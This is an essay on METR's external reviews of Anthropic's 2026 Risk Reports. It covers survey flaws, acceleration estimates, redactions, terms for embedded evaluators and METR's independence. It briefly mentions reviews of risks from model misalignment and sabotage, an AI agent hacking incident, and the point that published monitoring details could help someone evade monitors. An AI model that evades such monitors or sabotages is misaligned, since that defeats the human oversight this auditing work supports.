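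In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, contributing to a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

Much of the argument rested on a survey about how staff used the model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says the survey had 16 respondents and that Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if the other 15 had all answered "no" and were a random sample, up to 18% of all staff might still have answered "yes" (at 95% confidence). METR also criticised the survey's framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated responses to such questions.

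METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had considered whether a model could fully automate research, but not that AI could greatly speed up research before that point, which might also contribute to a catastrophe. Six months later, this omission had become the main subject of METR's work at the company.

METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the rating because its own evaluations suggested that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research and development in one of them. The evaluations are the better evidence, because a company could automate part of its own research without anyone outside hearing about it. The lack of public reports is therefore only weak evidence about use inside Anthropic.

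METR again wrote a second review, covering a planned revision that it expected Anthropic to publish in similar form. Someone who knew only that METR had agreed with the rating would have missed all of these problems.

### October 2026: a veto that Anthropic did not use

The review of the August report's misalignment section gave Anthropic the most control over what METR could publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes to wording and method after Anthropic's feedback but did not change its conclusions.

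An unused veto can still influence a review, because the reviewer knows about it while writing. METR disclosed the veto at the top of its review, which at least let readers take it into account. The limited material was probably a bigger constraint. METR had only Anthropic's internal report, so it could judge whether the argument was coherent but not whether the facts in it were right. In the pilot review, a request for details beyond the report exposed the mistake about training pressure.

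Anthropic had even more say over another METR text that autumn. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR signed off on the final wording. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

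The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, may also request an external review of a risk report. According to thezvi, it had not requested one for the August report.

### November 2026: eleven weeks inside the company

METR published two documents on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's research has become. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares the August report with what METR learned from the private version and other internal data.

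About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on the assessment for just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly six person-months, compared with four for the review of DeepMind's safety case. The team studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staff numbers, and records of how employees used AI. In length and access, the assessment was close to the second of the four AI Assurance Levels. But Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

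Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The published part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Calculation | Rate of improvement compared with before |
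|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of method affects the result at least as much, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An outsider with these figures alone could not rule out a small acceleration. METR based its firmer view partly on evidence it could not publish.

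METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI contributed. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Individual speed is also a poor guide to the company's speed, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

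### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reported the claim in those terms. The private version of the same report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below a factor of 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

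METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement of "less than two" was therefore accurate on that indicator, by 0.03. Reasonable estimates of the speed-up differed by far more than that, so METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. But a reader of the public report would have concluded that the models had not yet crossed the threshold, and might not have guessed how close they were to it.

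Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the team at Anthropic, went further. She read the assessment as showing that research had crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog thezvi. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

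METR could compare the two wordings only because it had both the public and private versions. A reviewer with similar access should compare the wording of every claim near a threshold and list any sentence that is more definite in the public version than in the private one.

### What Anthropic redacted in November

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

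The redactions most affect claims about the future. Readers can see from the benchmark analysis how fast models have improved, but they cannot judge whether the acceleration will continue because Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow it down. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, so another qualified person might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

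Anthropic said it redacted the details because they were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, made the same argument and called the details commercially sensitive, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The argument is plausible, since a competitor with an estimate of how much a training method helps would know whether to adopt it. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell which redactions serve which purpose. In the two sabotage reviews, METR had examined the company's redactions and found them reasonable on balance. This time, according to Brinsa, it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

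One remedy is to let others see the full evidence. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator with the same access could also test METR's interpretation without revealing anything to competitors.

### The terms for embedded evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes how the company would work with evaluators inside the company. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives outsiders deep access and asks them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or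 operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic was working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Six METR employees received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions only within categories defined in advance, whereas it could remove anything non-public from the November assessment. But Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs in a category, so a broad category such as "commercially sensitive" could let it remove nearly as much as before.

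As a safeguard, METR's approach to transparency allows it to disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers of the November documents therefore know which conclusions they cannot check. If METR had not been able to disclose this, they might have mistaken the benchmark analysis for all of METR's evidence.

### Whether METR is independent enough

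The writer SE Gyges had rejected the idea a month before the terms came out, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with "No" and makes several arguments:

- **Personal ties.** METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify it.
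- **Size.** METR has about 35 employees, of whom only some evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.
- **Money.** METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, meaning free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. A charity whose main funders are investors in Anthropic also paid for the organisation from which METR grew.
- **Authority.** Bank supervisors have the law behind them, but Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

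The last argument is the strongest, and the November assessment supports it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, whereas a bank cannot cancel part of an examination in this way. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

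The other arguments are weaker, though each has some merit. In August, METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, which should help with staffing. The free tokens are probably less of a concern as income than as a technical dependence. Bot Mutiny notes that METR used the tokens for the November assessment mostly to analyse data. If these were tokens for Anthropic's own models, any blind spot in those models could have affected both the company's research and METR's check on it. The audit protocol by Ghanem and Al-Bander gives this kind of overlap a low grade.

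One member of the November team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Disclosure lets readers take a conflict into account, though it doesn't remove it, and many auditors' ties are never made public.

METR's record gives some evidence of independence. It published the miscounted survey answer, would probably have rejected the February rating on the report's evidence alone, and questioned whether Anthropic had missed a warning threshold. A reviewer who only wanted to please the company would have done none of these. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in both sabotage reviews and both reviews of automated research. The ratings may have been right, but a lenient reviewer would also have accepted them, and outsiders need to see the evidence to tell the difference.

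Gyges's alternative is regulation that a company cannot opt out of. Anthropic has moved some way towards this. By 15 December 2026 it aims to propose ways for governments to back embedded evaluators, covering who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent. If a government appointed and paid the evaluators, Anthropic could no longer end a check it disliked. But the government would have to find qualified people, and much of the expertise is in organisations with the ties that Gyges describes.

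### Whether evidence must be public before anyone can audit

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditors need standards to audit against, and that none exist for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra considers companies' claims too vague to verify or disprove, and sees no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore recommends that outside investigators spend less effort on verifying claims and more on producing evidence, as scientists do, and that they publish as much of it as possible.

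She expects three benefits. Companies would learn how competitors handle practical problems such as monitoring, in enough detail to try the same methods. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company employees, could join the discussion about standards. The public could also judge whether evaluators were careless or overly friendly, since evaluators would have to show their evidence and methods.

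Cotra admits that complete transparency is impossible. She considers METR's report on the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face fairly close to the ideal, but even that report described its methods without giving the prompts. The November assessment, which the organisation she works for published six weeks after her essay, fell much further short of that ideal.

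The ratings in Anthropic's reports support her main point. An auditor can check whether 16 people answered a survey, but not whether a risk is "very low" if nobody has agreed what "very low" means. Verification can still find problems before an industry standard exists. METR's request for details led Anthropic to investigate and correct its answer about training pressure, and METR found the gap between public and private wording by comparing two versions of one report.

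Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence, but Anthropic redacts evidence to prevent this. These aims conflict more on some subjects than on others. Details of how a company monitors its agents would mostly help other developers make their systems safer, although they could also help someone evade the monitors. Estimates of algorithmic progress would mostly help other developers build more capable models sooner. The case for publication is therefore much stronger for evidence about safeguards than for evidence about research speed, and an evaluator could negotiate separate redaction rules for each before starting work.
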